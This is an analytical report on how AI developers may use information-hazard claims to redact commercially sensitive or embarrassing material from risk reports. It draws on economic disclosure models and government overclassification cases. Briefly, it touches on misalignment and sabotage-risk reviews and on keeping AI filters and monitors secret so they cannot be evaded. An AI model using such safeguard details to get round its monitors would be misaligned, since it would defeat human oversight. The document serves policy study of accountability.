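# Information-hazard claims as cover for commercial confidentiality in AI disclosures

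## Information hazards, trade secrets and how the two get mixed

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents about how dangerous those systems are, but black out parts of them. Sometimes they cite safety, saying the missing text would help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer, and sometimes they say it would help a competitor. Readers can't tell from the redaction alone which reason applies, or whether it hides a failed test or a broken promise. We need evidence to learn how often the safety explanation hides another reason and how anyone could tell, but we also need clear definitions of a few terms that people easily confuse.

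### Two definitions

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is the obvious example, but less detailed information can also be hazardous. A general idea can be enough for a capable reader, and demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will try to build one. Drawing attention to published facts can also make them more dangerous, because it helps an attacker choose among many options.

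This definition is wide. Bostrom's catalogue includes an "intellectual property hazard", the risk that another firm obtains a company's know-how and weakens its position, and an "embarrassment hazard", the risk that awkward facts damage a reputation. Whether something is a hazard also depends on who would be harmed. Bostrom notes that police knowledge of a criminal's whereabouts is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. A company that hid a bad test result to protect its reputation could therefore correctly call the result an information hazard. But a reader who sees "public safety" given as the reason for a redaction will understand something much narrower. In this report, a *hazard claim* is a developer's statement that publishing something would help someone cause harm, and a *commercial claim* is a statement that publishing it would hurt the developer's business.

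Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of the information outweigh the hazard. He also warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

The legal definition of a trade secret has a different purpose. Congress set two conditions in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for the federal chapter on trade secrets. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, has three elements because it lists actual secrecy separately. Nearly any subject matter can qualify, including scientific, technical, financial and business information.

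Neither condition concerns danger, so a passage can be both a trade secret and a hazard. An example is the design of a filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about pathogens. It cost money to develop, a rival would like to copy it, and an attacker would like to study it. A developer that redacts the design purely for safety has presumably also taken one of the "reasonable measures" that preserve a trade secret, so it gets the commercial protection whether or not it wanted it. A fact that merely makes its owner look bad fits the statute much less well because, on the wording alone, the value has to come from the use somebody else could make of the information, not from avoiding bad publicity.

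### The documents and who reads them

A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. The *Updates* index page of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists policies from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and others.

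A *system card* comes out with a new model and describes the dangers the developer considered, the test results and the safeguards. A *risk report* covers much of the same ground, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that it also gives the company's assessment of the overall risk and its reasons for going ahead anyway. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises a risk report every three to six months in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report must set out the threats, the evidence on what the models can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also disclose changes in safety practice since the previous report and any goals the company missed.

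The section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August rests on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. A gap in such an argument can do more damage than a gap in a table of scores, because a reader who is missing one premise may be unable to check the conclusion. A redaction is *material* when its content bears on whether the conclusion is right.

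Several versions of the same report circulate. Under its policy, Anthropic shares them as follows.

| Reader | Version |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | Unredacted |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body | The underlying report, with internal feedback |
| All staff with regular clearance | Minimal redactions |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic engages them | Redactions only to obey legal prohibitions or preserve Anthropic's legal rights |
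| The public | Redactions marked, with a brief reason where possible |

An *outside reviewer* is a person or body independent of the developer that examines its safety claims. Anthropic has committed to engaging one if the Trust requests it, or if the public version of a report on a model that can automate AI research omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, its board or the Trust decide whether the public version omits that much.

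Reviewers may not be free to publish everything they read. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, and that it redacted nothing. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) about two weeks later under different terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text.

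### What a hazard claim can cover

Anthropic names four grounds for redaction: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is open-ended. Embarrassment is not on it, and neither is retreat from an earlier promise. The legal ground concerns duties to keep quiet, such as export controls and contracts with third parties, and a fear of being sued is a different thing. A developer that wanted to hide any of these would probably have to borrow a label. Here are four invented sentences from a risk report, any of which could sit under a bar marked "public safety":

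- A trade secret: "We trained the biology filter on 40 million synthetic conversations, which a smaller model wrote and graded."
- An embarrassing result: "For eleven days in May the biology filter was off for one customer in ten, and no alarm sounded."
- A weakened commitment: "Since the last report we have stopped requiring a second engineer to approve changes to the monitoring system."
- Legal exposure: "The May failure probably breached our safety undertakings to two government customers."

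These are awkward because most of them could conceivably help an attacker. Someone who knows how the developer trained the filter can guess which kinds of input were missing from the training data. A dishonest employee can learn from the sentence about the engineers that no accomplice is needed. Attackers can learn from the outage that the alarms are poor, at least until the developer fixes them. Only the sentence about the government customers would be of almost no use to an attacker.

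Developers sometimes publish this kind of material. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a failure that Anthropic itself disclosed, and also describes a reworded threshold. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give such actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold. If it had redacted the change of wording and published only the conclusion, readers would have learned that the models did not meet the threshold, but not that the threshold had changed.

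A respectable argument for keeping some embarrassing material private is that disclosure can discourage candour. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts would become public. Engineers may likewise stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to be published. A developer that relies on this argument could state it openly, but it does not justify a "public safety" label.

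### False, stretched or insincere

A single redaction marked "public safety" might cover two sentences: the invented one about the eleven-day outage, and another describing a sign by which a user could tell that the filter was off. If the developer has since rebuilt the system so that the sign no longer means anything, publishing the sentences would not help an attacker, and the hazard claim is false. If the sign still works, the claim is true of the second sentence, but the developer has stretched it to cover the outage. The claim could also be true of both sentences without being the reason for the redaction, for example if the managers who ordered it had a product launch the following week and gave no thought to attackers.

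*Over-redaction* means withholding more than the stated reason justifies, whatever the motive. The false claim and the stretched claim both produce it. *Pretext* means giving a reason that is not the real one. The managers with the product launch used a pretext but did not over-redact. A nervous engineer who blacks out a whole page because one line looks risky has over-redacted without pretext. Many cases involve both faults, which is why people confuse them.

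A developer's reasons for withholding a passage are harder to judge when the developer worries about both attackers and competitors. A workable test is to ask whether it would still have withheld the passage without the commercial reason. If so, the hazard reason was real, even if the company also welcomed the commercial benefit.

To show over-redaction, a reviewer needs the unredacted text, the stated reason and enough expertise to compare them. METR (2026) made this comparison for five redactions in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought that the single "public safety" label should have mentioned operational security as well. METR could judge whether the labels fit the content without knowing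 why Anthropic's staff had chosen them.

Showing that a stated reason is a pretext takes a different kind of evidence, such as emails, earlier drafts, minutes or testimony from someone involved in the decision. Even an unredacted risk report contains none of this, and Anthropic does not ask its reviewers to look for it. It asks them to describe the scope of the redactions, say whether they agree with the stated reasons, judge whether the company has balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and say whether any redaction is material to a disagreement they have with the report. None of these tasks is about motive, so a reviewer can complete them all and find that a developer withheld far too much without learning whether its stated reasons were a pretext.

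A company's motive for a redaction hardly matters for that passage if the public should not have had the text anyway. But it matters for later redactions, because most readers will never see the redacted text and have to trust the stated reason. A company that cites "public safety" whenever that is convenient will also cite it when the claim is false.

### The acceleration claim

Suppose a developer withholds a training method and explains that rivals would use it to build stronger models sooner. This is an *acceleration claim*, a statement that publishing something would help rival AI developers move faster. Any harm would come through other companies' lawful work rather than through terrorism or theft, and the developer would lose part of its lead before that harm occurred. The claim is therefore both a commercial and a safety reason for withholding the method.

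A developer can believe in good faith that publishing a cheaper way to train models would be dangerous. Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as a separate danger threshold, partly because faster progress in AI could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to plausibly double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. A developer that takes this danger seriously would have a reason to keep such a method secret even if it had no products to sell.

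Bostrom tried to separate the two kinds of reason. He called the harm a competitiveness hazard if a competitor gains on us, and a development hazard if the technology would be likely to cause severe accidents or lend itself to abuse by many different people. He conceded that the line is vague and that some technologies pose both risks. A published training method, for example, strengthens particular rivals and also advances the whole field, and the developer cannot release it in a way that does only one.

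Two developers might redact the same paragraph and both correctly say that publishing it would speed up their rivals. If one thinks fast progress is dangerous and the other only wants to stay ahead, the safety reason is a pretext for the second developer alone, but a reader could not tell this from the paragraph itself. With ordinary hazard claims, the safety and commercial reasons do not always apply to the same information. For example, an attacker's route around a filter may be worth little to a competitor, and a price list is worth nothing to a poisoner. But for every trade secret about making models more capable, a developer can give both a commercial reason for secrecy and the safety reason that disclosure would accelerate progress.

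The developer's conduct elsewhere is only weak evidence about its sincerity. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down. Someone sincerely worried about speed would do that, but so might the head of a leading company that would gain if its pursuers slowed. Racing ahead does not prove insincerity either. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and a firm can believe that while developing AI as fast as it can. Secrecy that went against the developer's own interests would be stronger evidence, such as withholding an impressive result that investors would have liked to see.

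A reviewer can still check whether a passage contains anything a rival could use, and estimate roughly how long rivals would need to discover it. A training recipe clearly contains something useful. A bare figure for how much AI has sped up the company's research is more doubtful, because it reveals nothing about method. The developer could cite Bostrom's point that merely knowing a thing is possible encourages others to attempt it. That defence is weaker once the possibility is public, and according to Brinsa, Anthropic had already announced in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

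## Why developers have an incentive to claim too much hazard

Readers could assume that a redaction hides something bad. If they all did, most firms would be better off publishing. Economists have worked out when this pressure forces firms to disclose and when it fails, and claiming a hazard that nobody can check is a good way for a firm to escape it.

### How silence can force disclosure

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who knows several facts about a product and a buyer who must decide how much to buy. The salesman can report a fact precisely, report it vaguely or leave it out, but he cannot lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proved that if both behave sensibly and each correctly anticipates the other, the salesman discloses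 everything that matters to the purchase. He credited essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman.

Suppose products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller knows its own score. If all sellers stay silent, buyers expect a score of 50, so every seller above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining silent sellers then average 25, so those above 25 gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

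Milgrom's proof is shorter. A seller can always reveal the truth, so it will be vague only if that leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as the truth would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. But a buyer who understands how sellers behave is right on average, so the estimate can't ever be too high either, and the seller gains nothing by being vague.

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that leaves out a safety test result without explanation. Readers would assume the result was terrible, so a developer with a mediocre result would publish it to avoid that conclusion.

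Milgrom pointed out that this result needs a strong assumption, which is that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A developer that redacts nothing from a long risk report still has a similar choice about what to emphasise.

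### Two ways the pressure fails

*Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University teaching slides, gives two standard exceptions to the rule that readers can treat a firm's silence as the worst possible news. The rule fails if disclosure is costly, or if the firm may have no news to disclose.

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed the case where disclosure is costly in 1983. In the example above, suppose that publishing a score costs a seller the equivalent of 10 points. Sellers scoring below 20 now stay silent, and buyers expect a silent seller to score 10. A seller scoring 15 would raise buyers' estimate by 5 points by publishing, but lose 10 to the cost. If the cost doubles to 20, every seller below 40 stays silent. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's general result that a higher fixed cost raises the threshold for disclosure. Verrecchia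 later found that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it does the firm more damage.

A loss of business to competitors is a cost of this kind, so a truthful commercial claim fits Verrecchia's model. Readers who know the cost can still draw conclusions from silence. In the example, they know that nobody with a score above 20 would stay silent to save 10 points. But they can't draw that conclusion if only the firm knows the cost and can exaggerate it.

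*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers also withhold information that competitors could not use, such as a forecast that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and look like a manager with no news, which economists call *pooling*.

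A few sellers with no score can make it possible for many others to hide bad ones. If one seller in nine has no score, and buyers can't tell which, every seller with a score below 25 stays silent. A third of all sellers are then silent, and two-thirds of those are hiding a bad score. If one seller in four has no score, the cutoff rises to about 33.

The best firms may also stay silent. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while restaurants with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. Bond and Zeng's own explanation is that a firm may not know what its audience wants. An AI developer has this problem too, because a test result that reassures a regulator might disappoint an investor.

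### What a hazard claim adds

Dye's investors don't know whether there is anything to disclose, whereas a marked redaction shows readers that some text is missing. Readers still can't tell whether that text is dangerous or embarrassing. Developers that withhold real hazards are like the sellers with no score, because they have an innocent reason for silence and their presence makes it harder to identify developers that are hiding something embarrassing.

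Readers also have a reason to accept hazard claims that doesn't apply to commercial ones. If readers assume the worst about withheld information, a company with a trade secret can escape suspicion by publishing it, at some commercial cost, but a company withholding a real hazard can escape suspicion only by publishing something dangerous. Always assuming the worst would punish careful developers and reward reckless ones. So readers who care about safety will give hazard claims some benefit of the doubt, which a developer with something to hide can exploit.

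In a hypothetical report with 100 passages, 20 are hazardous, another 20 are embarrassing but harmless, and the other 60 are neither. The developer redacts every hazardous passage and some of the embarrassing ones, and labels all the redactions "public safety".

| Embarrassing passages that the developer redacts | Total redactions | Share of redactions that hide embarrassment |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 40 | 50% |
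| 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 5 | 25 | 20% |
| 2 | 22 | 9% |

Readers see only the total number of redactions. A developer that hid all 20 embarrassing passages could produce 40 redactions, but so could an honest developer with 40 hazardous passages. Readers therefore need an independent estimate of how much hazardous material to expect. If only five of the 100 passages were hazardous and the developer also redacted two embarrassing ones, two of its seven redactions (29%) would cover embarrassing material. A "public safety" label is therefore more suspicious in a chapter on staffing than in one on pathogens.

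This pooling also hurts honest developers. Suppose that a developer loses 10 points of public trust for each embarrassing passage it publishes, and that readers penalise each redaction according to the chance that it hides such a passage. A developer known to redact 20 embarrassing passages along with 20 hazardous ones loses 5 points on each of its 40 redactions, or 200 in total. A developer known to redact only the hazardous passages loses nothing on its redactions but 10 points on each of the 20 embarrassing passages it publishes, which is also 200. Over-redaction therefore gains nothing if readers know the developer's habits.

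But the developer decides about one passage at a time. If readers already suspect every redaction equally, the developer loses 5 points instead of 10 by hiding one more embarrassing passage. If readers wrongly believe that it hides only a tenth of its embarrassing passages, it loses about 36 points instead of 200 from 40 redactions. The developer would lose nothing by promising to redact honestly and keeping the promise, but readers have no reason to believe the promise unless somebody can check that it is kept.

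### When over-redaction pays

A fine could change this calculation. A developer that cares only about money gains by over-redacting when

benefit > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a developer faces a fine of $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of California's law on frontier AI, and gains $5 million by hiding a failed test because a large customer signs a contract before learning of the failure. The $5 million gain and the detection rates below are illustrative.

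| Chance of detection | Expected cost of a $1 million fine | Fine needed to cancel a $5 million benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $500 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $100 million |
| 20% | $200,000 | $25 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $10 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $5 million |

No detection rate makes a $1 million fine large enough here. The fine would deter less valuable over-redactions, such as one that saves the company $30,000 of awkward correspondence, if the chance of detection is above 3%. Actual deterrence would probably be weaker than the table suggests, because "detection" counts only if an enforcer finds the redaction, proves that it broke a rule and imposes the maximum fine. Proof is difficult when the developer can say that it honestly overestimated a danger.

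For a developer whose customers care about its honesty, lost business may matter more than the fine. If exposure would also cost the developer $100 million in cancelled contracts, a 5% chance of detection is just enough for the expected loss to outweigh the $5 million benefit.

### The person holding the pen

The employees who redact a company's documents can have reasons to over-redact even if the company gains nothing. The best evidence about such reasons comes from government. In *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, Goitein (2023), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told a US Senate committee that officials who fail to protect information later judged sensitive face harsh penalties, while nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying something wrongly. She traced this complaint back to 1956, when a Defense Department committee found that superiors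 might severely criticise a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely did so for over-protecting it. A House subcommittee reached a similar conclusion in 1958, as did the 9/11 Commission decades later.

An official in this position will sensibly classify anything doubtful. Suppose a document has a 1% chance of being sensitive, and wrongly releasing it would end the official's career, while wrongly classifying it would have no consequences for the official. The official is better off classifying it, even though doing so is unnecessary 99 times in 100. Time pressure adds to the incentive to classify. Goitein cites former Defense Department officials who admitted classifying virtually all their preliminary work because deciding that a document was *not* sensitive required a slow review.

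Harsher rules have not solved the problem of overclassification. President Nixon's classification order provided for a reprimand after repeated abuse. President Carter's allowed suspension or removal for deliberate overclassification, and the current order also covers negligence. Yet according to Goitein, agencies have no regular way to find the employees who overclassify. The penalty in the deterrence formula has risen, but the chance of detection has stayed near zero.

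A bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan emphasised accountability in its 1997 report, *Rethinking Classification*. Most classification is done by people who copy or paraphrase material that is already secret, or who follow a written guide. The report argued that they have little reason to think hard about a decision if nobody can trace it to them. When the commission's staff asked why certain slides were classified, some officials offered no pretext for over-redacting. They said that they were not sure, or that they always prepared their materials that way.

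The commission also thought that short explanations did little to stop senior classifiers from classifying by rote. They had to explain each decision, but could do so by naming a category from a list. The commission recommended a fuller written justification, including the damage that disclosure might cause. The CIA and the Department of Energy already required one and reported no significant burden. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), the Federation of American Scientists was less confident about a similar proposal from the Brennan Center, saying it was not self-evident that written explanations would have the desired effect. An anxious official may sincerely believe in the danger and have no trouble describing it. But a written explanation gives a later reviewer far more to check than the words "public safety" alone.

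An AI company's safety staff probably face some of the same pressures. Colleagues can identify the engineer who approved a passage that an attacker later uses, but few people outside the company will ever know if an engineer redacts a harmless one. The comparison with a government office that handles secrets is imperfect because companies have more people who want to publish, such as researchers who want credit for their work and sales staff who like impressive results.

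The harm from a real information hazard also falls mostly on strangers, who may never trace it to the company. A selfish company would therefore take too little care over hazards while hiding too much embarrassing information. The incentive to make false hazard claims does not imply that developers withhold too much hazardous information, and the same report could hide embarrassing facts by calling them hazards while disclosing details that are dangerous.

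### The argument from evasion

Many hazard claims in AI documents concern safeguards. The developer argues that if it explains how a filter or monitor works, attackers will learn to get around it. Police forces make the same argument about surveillance equipment, and Manes (2020), in *Secrecy & Evasion in Police Surveillance Technology*, calls it the "anti-circumvention argument". According to Manes, current US law lets police use this argument to keep far more secret than it can justify, which weakens democratic checks, public accountability and perhaps law enforcement itself.

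Phone trackers known as stingrays show how far such secrecy can extend. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, arrangements between federal agencies and the manufacturer, Harris Corporation, required local police to hide the devices' capabilities and uses from citizens, legislators and courts. Often the police even had to hide that they had the devices. Supporters argued that revealing the devices' capabilities would make them less effective.

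The hazard argument is hard to limit because nearly any fact about a safeguard could help somebody evade it. A list of the words that trigger a filter would help an attacker a great deal. The filter's failure rate would help a little, because the attacker could judge whether repeated attempts are worthwhile, and even knowing that the filter exists would help slightly. If any help is enough to justify secrecy, the developer can withhold everything. A better test compares how much a fact would help an attacker who already knows what is public with how much it would help the public judge the safeguard. Under this test, the case for publishing the failure rate is much stronger than the case for publishing the trigger words, which would help attackers more than the public.

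Manes proposes narrowing the laws that authorise this secrecy and requiring police to publish information about new technologies for public comment, so that the public can debate a technology before the police depend on it. The proposal is harder to apply to AI developers. Police departments answer to elected governments, and the public has a claim to know how they use their powers. A private developer can argue that it owes the public evidence of safety but not a say in the design of its filters.

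### The case for erring towards secrecy

A developer can redact far more than turns out to be necessary and still be right, because it can lift a redaction later but can't recall a published passage once people have copied it. Suppose a passage has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, and publishing it would give the public knowledge worth $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million, so the developer should withhold the passage. If it applied this rule to 50 such passages, about 49 would turn out to be harmless. An auditor who later counted those 49 as mistakes would be misjudging a sensible policy. The developer should still describe the risk as a 2% chance, and reconsider the redaction when it learns more.

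Critics of government secrecy accept part of this argument. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* called for zero tolerance of leaks that could help terrorists. It also argued that officials would protect important secrets better if they kept fewer secrets.

Caution is even more important when several developers know the same dangerous fact. If 12 companies have each discovered it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46%. The company most likely to publish is the one that has most underestimated the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

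Milgrom analysed a similar problem in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimates suggest. Similarly, a developer that thinks a fact is probably safe should consider why other developers have not published it, and may be right to hold back.

This is a strong argument for withholding a general method of making a pathogen more dangerous, which many laboratories might discover, but a much weaker one for withholding a fact that only one company knows, such as how long its filter was switched off. No other company can release that fact by mistake, and other companies' silence is not evidence of whether it is dangerous.

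A reputation for candour also gives a developer a reason not to abuse hazard claims. Anthropic's schedule of one risk report every three to six months, for example, means 10 to 20 reports in five years. If each report had an independent 5% chance of exposing an abuse, the chance of at least one exposure would be between 40% and 64%. After an exposure, readers would doubt the developer's honest redactions too. A company that expects to need the public's trust for years could rationally publish an embarrassing result now so that people believe it later when it withholds something dangerous.

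This incentive is stronger if nobody ever reads the unredacted text, because a dishonest developer can then keep its good reputation indefinitely. The incentive also depends on how long the developer expects to benefit from that reputation. A company that believes the next few months will decide whether it leads the industry may care much less about what readers think in five years.

The size of the effect cannot be determined from theory. The same simple model gives a share of 9% or 50% depending on how many embarrassing passages a developer hides, and the incentives described here don't determine that number. The size of the benefit and the chance of detection are also unknown. Even people with access to the documents can disagree widely about how much secrecy is justified. The Moynihan Commission reported official estimates that no more than a tenth of classified US documents were needlessly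 secret, but also a former White House official's estimate that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets.

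## What opened files and audits show about government secrecy

Researchers have evidence about government secrecy because governments eventually open some secret files and let auditors read others. When a file opens, anyone can compare the reason officials gave for secrecy with the text they were hiding. These comparisons show in detail how a claim went wrong, but the best-known cases are well known because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Auditors count the errors in a batch of documents, which gives them an error rate but usually little information about motives.

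### The B-29 crash report

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Nine men died, three of them civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force first refused to release the accident report because its regulations kept such reports private. After the trial judge rejected that argument, the Secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim that the plane had been on a secret mission with secret equipment aboard. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security. When the government refused the judge's order to let him read the report, he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000.

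The Supreme Court overturned that award in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The justices saw a "reasonable danger" that the report would mention the secret equipment, since testing it was the purpose of the flight. They accepted the claim without reading the report. They also thought the widows should have accepted the government's offer to let them question the three surviving crew members. The widows later settled for $170,000, about 75% of the original award.

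Judith Loether, whose father was one of the dead engineers, came across the declassified report online around 2000. In *Statement of Judith Loether*, Loether (2008) described its contents to a House subcommittee. With engine 1 on fire, the pilot shut down engine 4 by mistake, and the co-pilot mistakenly thought he had restarted it. The flight engineer then cut the fuel to engine 2 instead of the burning engine, leaving the bomber with one working engine out of four. The Air Force had also never fitted a heat shield meant to prevent such fires. Loether found nothing in the report about the secret project or its equipment, and no "SECRET" stamp.

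Justice Neil Gorsuch slightly overstated the case when he wrote, dissenting in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), that the report turned out to contain no state secrets, only convincing proof of negligence. The report named the squadron running the project and mentioned that the mission needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. According to the Justice Department's brief in *Herring v. United States*, a district court also found in it a detailed account of the work the Air Force required to fix the B-29's engine and mechanical problems, which might have interested a Soviet analyst in 1950.

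Loether and other relatives asked the courts to set the settlement aside, arguing that the government had obtained it by fraud. A federal appeals court refused in *Herring v. United States* (Aldisert, 2005). It held that the families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud directed at the court and had actually deceived it. Because the alleged lies were in sworn statements, the families also had to show perjury, and a statement is not perjury if it has a reasonable truthful reading.

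The case then depended on what "its" meant in the Secretary's objection to disclosing the plane's secret equipment and "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families took "its" to mean the equipment, which the report did not describe. Aldisert thought "its" more naturally referred to the airplane, and pointed out that the widows' own lawyers had read it that way in the 1950s. The report did discuss how the airplane worked, so the Secretary's statement could be true, and the fraud claim failed.

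*Herring* is a weaker defence of the Air Force than it seems, because the appeals court did not decide whether publishing the report would have been dangerous, or whether danger was the Air Force's real reason for withholding it. Aldisert explicitly left open whether the details about the mission were sensitive. Even if the Air Force's claim can be read as truthful, it may have covered far more of the report than it justified.

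In *Reynolds*, the Air Force withheld the whole accident report, including the crew's mistakes, but offered to let the survivors testify about the cause of the crash as long as they left out classified details. The Justice Department later wrote that it knew of no indication that earlier B-29 engine fires were classified at the time. If witnesses could describe the mistakes in open court, the Air Force could presumably have released the pages about them and blacked out the squadron, the mission and the technical repairs.

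The evidence supports over-redaction, but it doesn't establish that the claim was also a pretext. The timing is suspicious, because the Air Force raised military secrets only after its first argument had failed. But it was fairly open about its other motive. Its chief lawyer also swore that disclosure would discourage frank admissions in future accident inquiries. In its Supreme Court brief, the government argued mainly for a broad power to withhold documents in the public interest and devoted only a few pages to military secrets. Officials who had invented a military secret to win the case would probably have relied on it more.

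### A motive in writing

An Atomic Energy Commission memo from April 1947 records the real reason for keeping some documents secret. The commission had taken over the American nuclear programme after the Second World War. In the memo, Colonel O. G. Haywood told staff to classify as secret, and not release, any document about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The experiments included injecting hospital patients with plutonium. The memo became public in the 1990s, when the federal government investigated the experiments.

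The "secret" label was a pretext, because anyone who later saw it would have assumed that the document might help an enemy, and Haywood did not say that it would. He gave his reason in the memo, so this conclusion does not depend on how dangerous the experimental data were. A single memo shows that officials did this but not how often, and most people with such a motive would avoid writing it down.

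American rules now ban what Haywood ordered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the ban in *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006). Under the executive order then in force, officials could not classify information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", to prevent embarrassment or to restrain competition. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) replaced that order and kept the ban. The new order was still in force in August 2026, when the government's Information Security Oversight Office published *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

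The ban applies only when an official classifies a document in order to avoid embarrassment. Officials may still classify embarrassing documents if publishing them would damage national security. To show a breach, an auditor would need evidence of the official's aim, such as Haywood's memo.

Aftergood (2011), a longtime critic of excessive government secrecy, observed that the national security case for a secret is often uncertain or probabilistic, so people disagree about whether the secrecy is necessary. A decision that an auditor counts as an error may therefore seem reasonably cautious to another official.

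### Griswold and the Pentagon Papers

In 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret Defense Department history of American involvement in Vietnam. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold argued for the government before the Supreme Court that further publication would put national security in grave and immediate danger. The Free Speech Center's *Erwin Griswold* reports that he lost six to three and later changed his mind.

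He explained why in the *Washington Post* in 1989, writing that there was "massive overclassification" and that classifiers' main concern was "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The lie behind the secrets*). He also accepted that publishing the papers had done no actual damage to national security.

Griswold's opinion deserves more weight than most because he had worked with classified material and had argued the opposite in court. But he gave only his impression of other people's motives, with no count of cases. The lack of damage afterwards also doesn't prove there was no risk, since most small risks never cause harm.

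The secret brief he gave the justices in 1971 is better evidence because it lists specific dangers. In *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)*, the National Security Archive, a research group that presses for the release of government records, checked the brief's 11 claims against the papers themselves. Its findings on five of the claims are below.

| Danger claimed in the brief | What the National Security Archive found |
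|---|---|
| Offensive remarks about allies with troops in Vietnam | Eight mentions of three allies in more than 1,000 pages, none derogatory |
| Exposure of active CIA agents | Almost all the CIA officers named were publicly known senior officials; the one clandestine officer had left the agency |
| Exposure of continuing military plans | Plans from 1961 for blocking part of Laos, which the government later published in full |
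| A judgement about which weapons Russia could supply | A list of broad possibilities without numbers; censors cut the footnote in one place and left the identical note in another |
| Exposure of successes in intercepting communications | No intercepted communications |

The first of the 11 claims concerned volumes on peace negotiations that had never leaked. The government told the courts it did not know exactly which parts of the study had leaked, so the courts proceeded as if all of it had. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the rest, had held these volumes back because he feared the Nixon administration would use their release as an excuse to stop negotiating. The government's worry about the talks was therefore not absurd, even though the danger did not arise.

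The Archive is not neutral, and it wrote long after the war. It conceded that the Russians might have learned something from an ambassador's 1968 cable about their likely reactions. But some of its findings did not require hindsight. In 1971 a careful official could have checked whether the clandestine officer still worked for the CIA and seen that the plans for Laos were ten years old.

We can't infer much about motive from these mistakes. A lawyer trying to stop a newspaper at short notice, without knowing what it has, will tend to claim every danger he can think of. The Archive suspected that the brief mentioned prisoners of war mainly to impress the justices, since the negotiating volumes refer to prisoners only eight times. That is a guess from the text, and a lawyer who was genuinely worried about prisoners could have written the same passage.

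### Counting errors

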